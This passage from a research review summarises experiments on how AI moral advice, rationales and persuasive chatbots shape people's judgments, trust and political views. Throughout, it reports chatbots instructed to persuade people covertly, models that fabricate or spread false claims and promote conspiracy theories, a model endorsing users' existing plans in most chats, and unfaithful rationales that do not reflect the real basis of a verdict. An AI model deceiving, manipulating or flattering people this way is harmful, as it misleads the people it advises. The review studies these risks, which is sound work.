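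Deontological advice raised the odds of a deontological choice by 75% when it came from the AI and by 78% when it came from the expert. In a typical case, the share of deontological choices would rise from about 42% to about 56%. Utilitarian advice from either source made no significant difference. The gap between people given opposite advice was therefore about 14 points, far smaller than on the bridge problem in the American experiments.

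Wolff suggests that the explanations may have made the utilitarian advice fail, because arguing that one person should die for others draws attention to the killing, whereas a bare recommendation would not. The trolley results weakly support this, since 70% of people approved of the push after ChatGPT argued for it and 77% after it recommended it without giving reasons, but that difference could easily be chance. Wolff gave nobody a bare recommendation, so the dissertation cannot test the idea.

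The same study offers little support for the escape account. If people follow advice in order to escape a painful choice, they should follow it more often when lives are at stake than when choosing between a train and a bus. They followed it about equally often in both cases. Advice should also make hard choices feel easier, but the dissertation's results section reports that it made the hardest dilemmas feel less easy, while its discussion section reports the opposite.

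Wolff's other three studies found that both altruistic and egoistic advice influenced everyday decisions, that people relied on the advice's content and how helpful it seemed when an AI and a human disagreed, and that advice against a decision someone had already made often changed it. Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made little difference in any of the four studies.

### Live conversation and real money

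Conversations can also change people's moral judgments, at least when the chatbot is instructed to persuade. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people rated moral scenarios, then discussed four of them with a chatbot instructed to change their view and four with one that was not. Only the conversations with the first chatbot shifted their ratings, and the shift was larger two weeks later. Participants did not realise that the first chatbot had been told to persuade them, and they found the two equally convincing.

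Other evidence suggests that the effects can fade. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of robot advisers in military decisions, found that advice shifted choices for a time, but people often moved back towards their first preference once they heard an alternative. The two studies differ in too many ways for a comparison to show what makes a change last.

In a November 2026 experiment reported in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. The researchers would carry out the winner's decision. Before deciding, some people discussed it in a live chat with ChatGPT-5.5, others did so with another participant, and a third group had no adviser. About a quarter of the 572 people in the final sample were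 advisers.

ChatGPT wrote 525 words per conversation on average, compared with 64.5 for human advisers. It shared facts about the charity more often, and the odds that it justified a recommendation were about ten times as high. People also rated it as more trustworthy, giving it an average of 5.64 out of 7 against 4.35 for the human advisers, and found its advice more convincing.

Their donations did not reflect this. People advised by ChatGPT gave £25.80 on average, those advised by a person gave £28.30 and those without advice gave £30.40. None of the differences was statistically significant. Maier and colleagues calculated Bayes factors, which measure how much better the data fit one hypothesis than another. For the two kinds of adviser, the data fitted "no difference" about five times as well as "a difference", but for ChatGPT and no advice, only 2.4 times as well. The figures are compatible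 with ChatGPT having lowered donations by as much as £10 or raised them by about £1.

Donations were probably similar because ChatGPT and the human advisers suggested similar amounts. Nobody had told ChatGPT to argue for giving more or less, and the amounts it suggested averaged £36.70, compared with £35.90 for human advisers. When the researchers gave the model the decision outside any conversation, it gave the full £97 to charity all 20 times. In conversation, it adapted to the person and endorsed what they were already planning in 87% of chats, compared with 47% for human advisers. The experiment therefore provides little evidence of how far people would have followed ChatGPT if it had disagreed with them.

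It does include a small test of whether giving reasons made a difference in the conversations. Some advisers justified their recommendation and others did not, and people's donations changed by about the same amount either way. But the advisers chose whether to give reasons, and those who did may have been talking to people who were harder to persuade.

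## What citing a moral principle adds

The reasons in the laptop experiment were mostly specific to the case, such as the uncle's trust or the extra $100. Models also appeal to general moral principles, such as a duty, a right or the greatest total benefit, and Kasat and colleagues found that models' answers do this far more often than people's. A rationale that cites such a principle, or *principle-citing rationale*, also has implications for cases nobody has asked about yet.

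"Your uncle is counting on you" supports keeping one promise. "People should keep their promises even when breaking them would pay" also covers promises to a neighbour or an employer, so a reader who thinks the adviser follows this rule can predict its verdict on both. Unlike an ordinary reason, the principle therefore gives an assurance that similar cases will get similar verdicts. The adviser would presumably have said the same to the uncle, and will say the same next time. If the principle did not produce the verdict, the reader has no grounds to expect this consistency.

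### The like-cases test

Suppose the model had advised the landlord against eviction on the principle that nobody should lose their home because of a hardship they did not cause. The landlord has a second tenant, who is two months behind with the rent after an illness. The tenant did not cause the illness, so under that principle the model should advise against eviction again, but it recommends eviction.

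Principle: any tenant who is behind because of a hardship they did not cause should stay

First tenant (lost a job): the principle applies, and the verdict is "stay"

Second tenant (fell ill): the principle applies, and the verdict is "evict"

A model that applied the principle to both tenants would have reached the verdict "stay" in both cases. Some other factor must have made the verdicts differ, and it was missing from the rationale for the first one.

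The model could reply that the second case is special, perhaps because the landlord would now lose the flat to the bank. That may be a good reply, since many moral principles can be outweighed by other considerations. But then the landlord's finances also count, which the first rationale did not mention. The test is most informative when the second case differs only in something the principle treats as irrelevant. GPT-5.2 failed a test of this sort when Mayne and colleagues swapped the pedestrians' genders. Relabelling the answer options, as Oh and Demberg did, is another such test, since no moral principle depends on the labels.

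As with other counterfactual tests, a pass is weaker evidence than a failure, because a model that always favors tenants would also return "stay" both times. The landlord could check for this by describing a tenant who gambled the rent away, whom the principle does not protect. If the verdict is still "stay", the cause of the hardship may not have affected the earlier verdicts either.

### How people judge inconsistent advisers

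People penalise an adviser who treats like cases differently, at least when someone sets the cases side by side. *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* (Myers and Everett, 2025) reports four studies with 2,604 people in the UK, two of which resemble the like-cases test. In the larger of these, 377 participants read about an armed man who has planted explosives in an office. He offers to call off the explosion if James, an employee, kills a randomly chosen colleague. Participants then read two variants. One replaces James with a woman named Julie, which should make no moral difference. The other raises the number of people saved from five to about 1,000, a change that arguably matters morally.

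| Adviser | Should James kill one to save 5? | Should Julie kill one to save 5? | Should James kill one to save 1,000? | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always against killing | No | No | No | Highest |
| Always for killing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Middle |
| Changes with the numbers | No | No | Yes | Middle |
| Changes with the gender | No | Yes | No | Lowest |

All the differences in trust were significant except the one between the two middle advisers. The pattern persisted when Myers and Everett accounted for how much participants agreed with each adviser. An earlier study with 189 people gave a similar result. It used a dilemma about smothering a crying baby to keep soldiers from finding people in hiding, and participants had the least trust in the adviser that changed its mind when the method changed from a hand to a pillow.

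The advisers in these two studies gave verdicts without citing principles, and participants had to infer a pattern from three answers. They most trusted an adviser who never changed its answer, which is different from applying a principle consistently. Someone who would kill one person to save 1,000 but not to save five may be following a coherent principle with a threshold. A model that merely leaned towards the word "no" would give the same answers as the most trusted adviser. Before rating the advisers, participants also saw a summary of how each had responded to the changes. The landlord would have to compile such a summary alone.

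### Which principle the adviser cites

In their other two studies, Myers and Everett had every adviser cite a principle and varied which one. A utilitarian adviser recommended killing one person to save several because "an important principle in ethics is to think about the greater good". A non-utilitarian adviser refused, on the principle that killing is wrong even when it has good consequences. Participants learned whether the adviser was a human expert or an AI. The researchers wrote all the advice and did not vary whether the cited principle was faithful.

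In both studies, people trusted the AI less than a human who gave the same advice. They were also less willing to rely on it for other issues, and would blame someone more for following its advice. Still, participants tended to rate the AI's trustworthiness above the midpoint of the scale.

The effect of citing the greater good on trust depended on the dilemma. In the first of these studies, with 1,008 people, utilitarian advisers earned less trust when the death was the means of saving others, as with smothering the baby. They earned more when the death was a side effect, as when someone redirects poisonous gas from a crowded hospital room to a room with one person in it. But most participants themselves favoured redirecting the gas. After the researchers accounted for participants' own views, they found lower trust in utilitarian advisers in both kinds of dilemma.

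The other study, with 1,030 people, added choices between helping strangers and helping someone close, such as whether an engineer should spend a week building houses for charity or keeping her lonely mother company after an operation. Advisers who favoured the greater good earned less trust here too, though participants' own views accounted for the difference. In dilemmas about killing, these advisers were still trusted less after accounting for participants' views, but the gap was smaller for AI advisers than for human ones. People may expect an AI to favour the greater good. They were more surprised when it gave non-utilitarian advice, and in the study with the explosives, 48.5% picked the adviser who always favoured killing as the one most likely to be an AI.

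Participants who agreed with the AI's recommendation still expected to disagree with it in future more than they would with a human, even though it had cited a principle, which should make an adviser's next verdict easier to predict. Myers and Everett suggest that people treat good moral advice from an AI as something of a fluke. Participants might have expected even more disagreement if the AI had cited no principle, but no group received advice without one.

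Participants reported their trust but did not have to act on the advice, so their ratings may be a poor measure of reliance, which did not follow trust in the laptop experiments. Wolff found that only duty-based advice shifted people's choices. That result is closer to a measure of reliance, and it agrees with these trust ratings.

### Agreement, authorship and the language of costs and benefits

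*A moral Turing test*, published in August 2026 by three researchers, one of them at Google DeepMind, measured how much people agreed with moral judgments that were not labelled as human or AI. The team collected verdicts and short justifications for 60 scenarios from people and two versions of GPT-3.5. Another 230 people each read about 45 of these judgments, guessed whether a person or an AI had written each one, and said whether they agreed with the verdict and the justification. They earned a small bonus for every correct guess.

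In the first two experiments, with 153 people, readers guessed the author correctly 64% of the time for the older version of the model and 71% for the newer one. The effect of the true author on agreement depended on the scenario:

| Type of scenario | Agreement by true author | Agreement by believed author |
|---|---|---|
| Not moral (such as when to buy a computer) | Higher for people's answers | Higher if believed human |
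| Moral, with indirect harm (such as diverting a trolley) | No significant difference | Higher if believed human |
| Moral, with direct harm (such as pushing someone off a bridge) | Higher for the AI's answers | Higher if believed human |

The researchers interpret the right-hand column as a bias against AI. But they did not assign these beliefs, so it could also be that readers who like a justification conclude that a person wrote it. In a third experiment, the team had a model shorten the AI's answers and add spelling mistakes. Readers then guessed the source correctly less than 60% of the time, and the preference for the AI's answers on direct harm disappeared. People still agreed more with answers they believed a person had written.

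The researchers trained a statistical model to predict agreement from the text. Words about costs and benefits, such as "lives", "save" and "deaths", predicted disagreement. "Murder" predicted agreement, and it often appeared in statements of principle, for example that murdering innocent people is always wrong. This resembles the lower trust in utilitarian advisers, but it is weaker evidence. Words such as "lives" and "save" occur mostly in dilemmas about direct harm, where few people endorse the sacrifice anyway, and the agreement score combined the verdict with the justification. The researchers also did not test the same justification with and without cost-benefit language, which would have isolated the effect of that language.

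Readers also took that language as a sign that an AI had written the text. The models favoured sacrificing people for the greater good no more than human participants did, and the newer version favoured it less when the harm was direct. A text can therefore use the vocabulary of a moral theory even though its author's verdicts do not follow it, which makes it hard for readers to infer from the wording of a single answer which principle a model applies.

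The two versions of GPT-3.5 are now very old, and the researchers did not preregister their analyses. They think the effect of who people believe the author is will be the finding most likely to hold for newer models, since it depends less on how well the model writes.

A Chinese experiment complicates the idea that utilitarian advice makes an AI look bad. *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) reports that Lianshan Zhang and Mei Yin Zhao had 447 people chat with a bot about stress for 20 turns. The bot was either warm, with emojis and expressions of care, or formal and efficient. Participants then read a dilemma, with or without lives at stake, and the bot either accepted harm to one person for the sake of others or refused on principle.

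Tone alone did not much affect how moral the bot seemed. When no lives were at stake, people tended to find the warm bot more trustworthy and more capable of moral feeling. When lives were at stake, they saw more moral agency and feeling in the formal bot, particularly if it accepted harm to one person to save more people. Overall, they attributed slightly more moral emotion to a bot that accepted this trade-off. Zhang thinks they may have read its choice as concern for the people it would save. Moral emotion is not the same as trust, and the participants were mostly young, urban and highly educated. Still, the results suggest that the impression a principle makes depends on the stakes and on who delivers it.

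### Advice rated above an ethicist's

AI systems earn high ratings for everyday moral advice. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) found that Americans rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than that of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who answers readers' dilemmas in the *New York Times* column *The Ethicist*. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, the preprint version involved 900 raters and 50 dilemmas, and found no significant difference in how nuanced the advice seemed.

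Some of the columns may have been in GPT-4o's training data. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) avoided this problem in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* by using 20 columns published after the release of GPT-4, the model they used. They also gave it an example of Appiah's writing so that it would match his style. Their main experiment had 642 participants in three groups. Before seeing any advice, people said they would prefer an AI's advice to a human expert's for 27.4% of the dilemmas. Participants who read both pieces of advice and knew who had written each found the AI's more useful in 46.8% of cases, while those who did not know found it more useful in 53.7%.

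The rise from 27.4% to 46.8% is hard to interpret, because the researchers asked the first group whose advice they wanted and the others which advice was more useful. The other comparison is easier to interpret, and it shows that knowing the source lowered preference for the AI's advice by about seven percentage points. Meincke and colleagues suggest that people may warm to these systems because advice in ordinary language, with arguments, makes the AI's thinking seem transparent. That impression is mistaken if the arguments are unfaithful.

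Neither team separated the principles in the advice from its other qualities, so high ratings could reflect sound judgment, useful detail or fluent prose. In an earlier study, Aharoni and colleagues' *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), people rated GPT-4's moral explanations above those of university students. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), a published reply, attributes that advantage to style. Abstract advice might also put people off. On four of the 20 dilemmas that Meincke and colleagues used, people who had read the AI's advice favoured the AI less than others who had not yet read it. In these cases, Appiah had told the reader plainly what to do, while GPT-4 had been more abstract. However, the researchers noticed this difference only afterwards, and the four dilemmas were also less emotional than the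 rest.

### Long conversations with a principled chatbot

Reading one rationale exposes a person to a moral principle much less than talking through 20 dilemmas with a chatbot that always argues from that principle. For such conversations, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, instructed one version of GPT-4o to hold deontological (duty-based) principles and another to hold utilitarian ones. A validation study confirmed that each version gave answers in line with its principles, so the stated principles were probably closer to being faithful than in the other experiments on moral advice. However, the researchers did not run counterfactual tests.

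They measured people's moral leanings with ten dilemmas in which a harmful act does a lot of good and ten in which a similar act does little good. From the share of harmful acts that a person rejects, the method, called process dissociation, calculates two scores:

Utilitarian score = P(reject | little good) − P(reject | much good)

Deontological score = P(reject | much good) / (1 − utilitarian score)

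For example, a person who rejects eight of the ten acts that do little good and four of the ten that do much good has a utilitarian score of 0.4 and a deontological score of 0.67.

In the first study, 124 people judged the dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed each one with their assigned chatbot before judging it again. Two weeks after that, they judged the dilemmas alone once more. The researchers report the scores on a scale centred near zero.

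| Chatbot | Score it was expected to raise | Before | With the chatbot | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deontological | Deontological | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Utilitarian | Utilitarian | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

Each chatbot had a large effect on the matching score, raising it by about one standard deviation, and did not significantly change the other score. Between 70% and 80% of the rise remained after two weeks. The decline was statistically significant only for the deontological score, so Lyu and colleagues infer that utilitarian leanings last longer. But the two declines were similar in size (0.23 and 0.16), and Lyu and colleagues did not report a direct test of the difference.

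The researchers take the persistence as a sign that people had internalised the chatbot's arguments. But participants judged the same 20 dilemmas each time, so some may have remembered the verdicts they had reached with the chatbot. Someone who has adopted a principle should also apply it to new cases.

The deontological score can also rise when a person simply becomes more reluctant to approve of any act, which can look like a stronger commitment to duty. If the person in the example became slightly more inclined to reject any proposed act, and rejected nine and five acts instead of eight and four, the utilitarian score would stay at 0.4 but the deontological score would rise from 0.67 to 0.83.

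The second study did include new cases. In it, 274 Americans first judged the dilemmas, either alone or in discussion with one of the chatbots. They then imagined that their local government was considering 11 policies, including compulsory organ donation, a ban on most private gun ownership and the torture of terrorists, and rated each one. The deontological chatbot raised deontological scores, and people with higher scores were less favourable to the policies. Lyu and colleagues estimate that, by raising these scores, the chatbot lowered voting intentions for all 11 policies and agreement with ten of them, typically by 0.2 to 0.5 points on a seven-point scale. The utilitarian chatbot had no significant effect on policy views through utilitarian scores.

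These estimates combine the chatbot's effect on the scores with the association between scores and policy views. Randomly assigning chatbots doesn't rule out other causes of that association. Religious people, for example, might score high on duty and oppose abortion whether or not they had talked with a chatbot.

The researchers had predicted a general drop in support, reasoning that enacting a policy is an action that could violate a moral value, while leaving things as they are feels safer. A general reluctance to approve of things would produce the same pattern. The study also does not show that the chatbots changed any real decision, because participants only said how they would vote on imaginary proposals.

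### Whether a principle amplifies overreliance

None of these experiments varied both whether the adviser cited a principle and whether that principle had produced the verdict. In the two studies that compared principles, every adviser cited one, and both of Lyu and colleagues' chatbots argued from one. No group received the same verdicts with an ordinary reason or with none, so the experiments cannot show how much the principle itself contributed to trust or to the change in people's views.

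Citing a principle probably has little extra effect for a single verdict on a familiar dilemma, since reasons of any kind seemed to add little in the trolley and laptop experiments. An unfaithful principle could do more harm over a series of verdicts, because the reader may rely on later answers believing that they follow the same principle. The studies of inconsistent advisers are closest to this situation, but they measured trust rather than reliance.

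An experiment could test what citing a moral principle adds, even though moral questions have no agreed correct answers. Researchers would recruit people who already accept a certain principle and show them a verdict that agrees with it, citing the principle to half of them and giving the other half an ordinary reason. The system would then give a second verdict that contradicts the principle. Anyone who accepted both verdicts would be wrong by their own standards.

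Amplified overreliance = share following both verdicts after the principle − share following both after the ordinary reason

A second pair of groups would need to see a system that actually applies the principle, to check whether readers rely on it more than on a system that only cites it. The difference in the formula could also be negative, because a cited principle may make people more willing to accept the next verdict but also gives them something definite to check that verdict against.

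## Reasons given for policy positions and official decisions

A city's decision on whether to cap rents affects thousands of flats and depends on both facts and values. A cap keeps rents down for current tenants, but it may also discourage building, and economists can try to measure by how much. How to weigh the security of current tenants against the chances of people still looking for a flat is a matter of values. An AI system's rationale for or against a cap will usually mix the two, so readers can check some of it against evidence but have to judge the rest for themselves.

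Public decisions also bind people who never asked for advice, such as someone whose benefit claim is refused after failing an automated check. The landlord, by contrast, can ignore a chatbot. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) summarises the legal scholars Calo and Citron's argument that automated agencies can cut short due process, public participation, reason-giving and court review, and so weaken citizens' grounds for accepting an agency's authority. If so, officials owe people reasons whether or not those reasons make anyone more willing to comply, and a reason that had nothing to do with the decision doesn't meet that obligation.

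### Factual claims and political persuasion

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports probably the largest set of experiments on AI and political opinion. In these experiments, 76,977 UK adults talked with one of 19 language models, in conversations that covered 707 political issues and lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers told the model which position to argue for, and participants rated their agreement with that position on a 100-point scale before and after. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

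Hackenburg and colleagues also gave each model one of eight instructions, chosen at random. A basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible raised agreement by 8.3 points compared with the control group. An instruction to supply facts and evidence raised it by 10.6 points, the largest effect of the eight. Moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values, raised agreement less than the basic instruction. Across the eight instructions, each extra checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The researchers assigned the instructions at random but not the number of claims, so this association may partly reflect other changes the instructions made, such as to the tone or quality of the arguments.

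Another language model rated the accuracy of more than 466,000 claims and judged 81% of them accurate. Its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a subset of the claims. A smaller share was rated accurate when the most persuasive models had been told to concentrate on facts.

| Model | Accurate claims under other instructions | Accurate claims when told to use facts |
|---|---|---|
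| GPT-4o (March 2025 version) | 78% | 62% |
| GPT-4.5, second experiment | 70% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5, third experiment | 82% | 72% |

GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when told to use facts and fewer than 10 otherwise. Participants who got the fact-heavy version heard roughly twice as many true claims, but the number of false claims rose from about two to nine or more.

The false claims may have been a by-product of making so many claims, rather than what persuaded people. When the researchers told Llama 3.1 405B to use fabricated information, it was no more persuasive than under the standard instruction to use facts. However, the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points, so this was a weak test of whether false claims persuade people.

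Arguments may add more to a recommendation here than in the trolley and laptop experiments, because few people already know how rent caps have worked in other cities. Hackenburg and colleagues can't confirm this because they had no group that received only a recommendation. A study of elections in the US, Canada and Poland comes closer to testing it. According to PsyPost, a conversation of about six minutes moved American voters' support for a candidate by nearly four points out of 100, and chatbots barred from using facts lost more than half of their persuasive power.

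### AI against expert persuaders

If the volume of information persuades people, a model should have an advantage over any human who has to type. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which reports four experiments with 6,923 people as the audience. In the first three, AI systems and human persuaders argued for positions on ten UK policy issues in text conversations. The human persuaders included elite debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. These debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

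| Human persuaders | Their effect on agreement, compared with control | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. Afterwards, the debaters wrote longer messages and made more factual claims, but did not become significantly more persuasive. The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply in under a second. But when the researchers held it to about 55 words every 92 seconds, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

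That restriction cut the AI's checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, and the number of accurate claims for 75%. But besides containing fewer claims, shorter, slower messages give the reader more time to think of objections.

Participants seemed largely unable to tell which claims were false. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation barely correlated (0.05) with whether people felt their partner had lied or made things up. People also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. These are associations, since the researchers did not randomly vary accuracy, but they are consistent with the experiments in which people believed deceptive explanations of false headlines.

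In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by about 21 pence over the control group, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. The lottery experiment by Maier and colleagues found no such increase, but nobody had told ChatGPT to raise donations. In the fourth experiment, the researchers told Claude to ask for money and explain what each donation would achieve.

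Most of the change in opinion had faded when 2,782 people from the first three experiments rated their views again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to an undetectable 0.4. The difference in donations had also disappeared by a follow-up about four and a half months after the conversations.

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven models with standard campaign advertisements in experiments with 19,145 people and found the models more persuasive. Claude models had the largest effects and Grok the smallest. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizeable effects on political behaviour as well as on attitudes. However, according to the 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues,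 earlier research had found that effects on attitudes and behaviour can be unrelated, and that conversations packed with information do less to make people act.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

People in these experiments had agreed to a conversation about politics. By contrast, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested a chatbot that argued covertly during ordinary use. The study randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for eight weeks. The first group's chatbot covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them then had a single openly persuasive conversation.

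Eight weeks of covert argument shifted opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes–no question about the policy, compared with 21 points for the single open conversation. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation.

The two figures come from conversations that differed in more than openness. The covert chatbot could argue only when the user raised the subject, so it may have had few chances. The open conversation also came at the end, so its effect had less time to fade. The study therefore doesn't show that people are good at resisting hidden arguments. It suggests that a system has little influence on a policy question that its users seldom discuss with it. Someone who asks an AI system whether the city should cap rents has raised the subject,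 but most systems aren't instructed to argue against whatever the user believes.

In the experiments by Hackenburg's team, and with the covert chatbot, the position came before the arguments, so the arguments had not produced it. The researchers varied how much information people received and, to a small extent, whether it was true, but they did not vary faithfulness. Readers who know they are hearing from an advocate have little reason to care how the advocate came to hold the position, but those who ask a chatbot for its own assessment may take its reasons as a record of how it weighed the question. An unfaithful rationale misleads these readers even if every fact in it is correct.

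### When persuasion becomes overreliance

Suppose that 40% of a group support a rent cap, and that 52% do after talking with a model that argues for one. The model has persuaded some of them, but this doesn't show that anyone relied on it too much, because some of the new supporters may have learned something true. Overreliance requires a wrong answer or, on the broader definition in *Show me the evidence* (2026), a decision that people should not have left to the system. Rent caps, like evictions, have no agreed set of right answers to check against. The social scientist Felix Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, describes persuasion as changing people's minds with reasons that they can inspect and reject, and contrasts it with manipulation, which works by deception.

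The factual claims in a policy argument can be checked, so researchers can test how much of the change depended on false ones. They would give a second group an equally long argument for the same policy, with every false claim replaced by a true one.

Support gained from false claims = support after the original argument − support after the argument with only true claims

If support in the second group reached 44%, then 8 of the 12 points depended on false claims, which would be good evidence of overreliance on the model's factual claims. If support there also reached 52%, the false claims would have made no difference to overall support, though people who read them might still have believed some of them. The false claims are replaced rather than deleted because an argument could become less persuasive just by being shorter or making fewer claims.

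Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, ran something close to this comparison on conspiracy theories, which make factual claims. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans discussed a theory they were unsure about with a chatbot that argued either for or against it and was allowed to lie. The chatbot could raise belief substantially as well as lower it, and the researchers found no consistent advantage for the truth. People whose chatbot promoted the theory rated the chatbot as more informative, and reported more trust in AI, than people whose chatbot argued against the theory.

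When Costello and colleagues told the model to give only accurate information, it became far less effective at promoting conspiracies. This suggests that much of its earlier influence depended on inaccurate material, although the instruction may also have made the model argue less forcefully. Later corrections reversed the increase in belief. Where the theory was false, the increase is clear evidence of overreliance, because people trusted the system and moved towards a wrong answer.

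Overreliance is harder to establish on the value side of a policy question. A person could accept only true claims and still reach a conclusion that conflicts with their own priorities. Someone who cares most about people without a home might come to support a rent cap after hearing only about current tenants' savings. To detect this, researchers would need to record people's priorities beforehand, then check whether they keep their new position after hearing a fair account of the other side. If they change back, that would suggest the one-sided selection had caused the original shift. Even then, the second account could have been the more misleading one, so researchers would need to balance the two carefully.

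### Explanations to the people affected

In *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) tested how two kinds of openness about an algorithm affect trust in an agency's decisions. *Accessibility* means that the algorithm is open to inspection, and *explainability* means that people can get an understandable account of its decisions. Participants considered either a refused visa application, where officials have little discretion, or a suspicion of welfare fraud, where they have more.

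Explainability increased trust more than accessibility did. Some of the effect also extended to trust in the human official, but the effects of transparency differed between the visa and welfare cases. FORRT, an organisation that catalogues replications, lists a 2025 replication by Fang and colleagues as mixed. The replication confirmed that explanations raised trust, but found that accessibility mattered too.

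These experiments varied whether people received an explanation. They used invented cases, so they could not show whether people would trust a real agency less if its stated reason for a refusal were not the actual one.

Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues (2025), in *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems*, used a mock version of a system that the Dutch police run. In a representative survey experiment with 717 people, some participants saw a procedural explanation, a rationale for the recommendation, or both. Each of these increased trust and made people more likely to follow the recommendation. A second experiment, with 1,005 people, tested explanations that told citizens what to do to get the outcome they wanted.

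Nieuwenhuizen and colleagues suggest that people may respond to the effort a government makes to explain itself, "regardless of the nature of this explanation". The placebo explanations in the diet app also raised trust. If people respond to the effort, an agency could gain trust by giving a rationale that had nothing to do with its decision. But the experiments varied only whether people got an explanation and what kind, and didn't test a false or unfaithful one. Some absurd reasons for moral advice have also backfired.

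The general public may also trust these systems more than the people subject to their decisions do. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* describes research on AI in welfare decisions. People who did not receive benefits consistently overestimated how much recipients trusted AI, even when the researchers paid them for accurate guesses. A hypothetical right of appeal increased trust only slightly and did not overcome recipients' basic opposition. A survey of the general public could therefore suggest that an explanation will satisfy people, even though most of those who receive it will still object.

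Reasons may also matter when people have to live with a collective decision they voted against. *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026) reports that participants' willingness to abide by an outcome depended less on whether they agreed with it than on whether it felt justified and transparent. Some asked for a sentence or two on why a proposal had failed. One admitted to questioning the legitimacy of the process only when a proposal failed. These findings rest on participants' own comments. A plausible but unfaithful rationale could also make a decision feel justified.

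### Reasons that people can challenge

A person who receives an official reason may want to use it as well as believe it. Suppose that the landlord's tenant applies to the council for an emergency rent grant, and an automated system refuses. The letter cites a written rule that applications must arrive within 28 days of a missed payment. The tenant can ask three things about this reason:

- whether it is true, meaning that the rule exists and the application was late
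- whether it is relevant, meaning that the rule covers emergency grants
- whether it is faithful, meaning that the system refused because of the date

The tenant can look up the rule and check the postmark, which makes a written rule easier to test than a broad moral principle. But neither check shows whether the date decided the case. If the system had given the tenant a low score because of their address, the tenant could prove that the application arrived on day 20 and still receive a second refusal for some other stated reason, because the appeal would not have addressed the score. The same problem can arise when a platform removes a post and cites its harassment rule. The user may rewrite the insult and have the new version removed because of a link that the notice never mentioned.

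An official with access to the system could run the counterfactual test by changing the date on the application and resubmitting it, but the tenant usually can't. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* cites the legal scholar Ashley Deeks's view that judges should sometimes demand explanations of algorithmic decisions so that judicial review is meaningful. The tenant's inability to run the test is one reason for that view.

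A citation could encourage the tenant to appeal by giving them something definite to dispute, or discourage an appeal by making the refusal look required by law instead of chosen by the council. Measuring trust would not distinguish these effects, so researchers would have to count appeals and check whether people appealed wrong decisions more often than correct ones.

In research by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) on AI in lending, participants judged whether AI-assisted credit decisions were correct across five borrower profiles. The FCA concluded that consumers may welcome more information about how an algorithm works, but that this information can make them worse at challenging errors. It cautioned that the result may be specific to the study's design. The research concerned how much people were told, so it does not show how unfaithful reasons would affect them.

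### People who review AI recommendations

In many agencies, an official must decide whether the reasons given for an AI recommendation are good enough to accept it before it takes effect. In predictive policing, a system marks places as likely sites of crime. *A Predictive Policing Case-Study* (2025) tested several forms of explanation for such a system on 12 expert users and 180 members of the public. None helped people adjust their trust to how trustworthy the system was. Participants often favoured information that agreed with what they already believed (confirmation bias).

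The study varied the form of the explanation but not its faithfulness, and 12 experts are too few to show how police officers in general would respond. Its result is still consistent with the experiment by Park and colleagues, where people reported more errors in arguments for unwelcome verdicts. Reviewers can also miss a discriminatory rule when the details given are true, as in the bar-exam experiment.

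*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) examined parole decisions made by 48 participants. They agreed with the AI's recommendation 58.9% of the time when they saw it alone and 56.6% of the time when it came with an explanation about fairness. The difference was not statistically significant. A rough calculation from the reported statistics gives a 95% range from a drop of about 7 points to a rise of about 2, so the explanations probably did not make people much more likely to agree with the AI. Participants' confidence in their decisions changed very little.

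The title reports an improvement in fairness, so the explanations may have changed which recommendations people accepted more than how many. The agreement rate cannot show this, because it combines agreement with the AI's correct and incorrect recommendations.

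## When deferring to a reasoned moral verdict is a mistake

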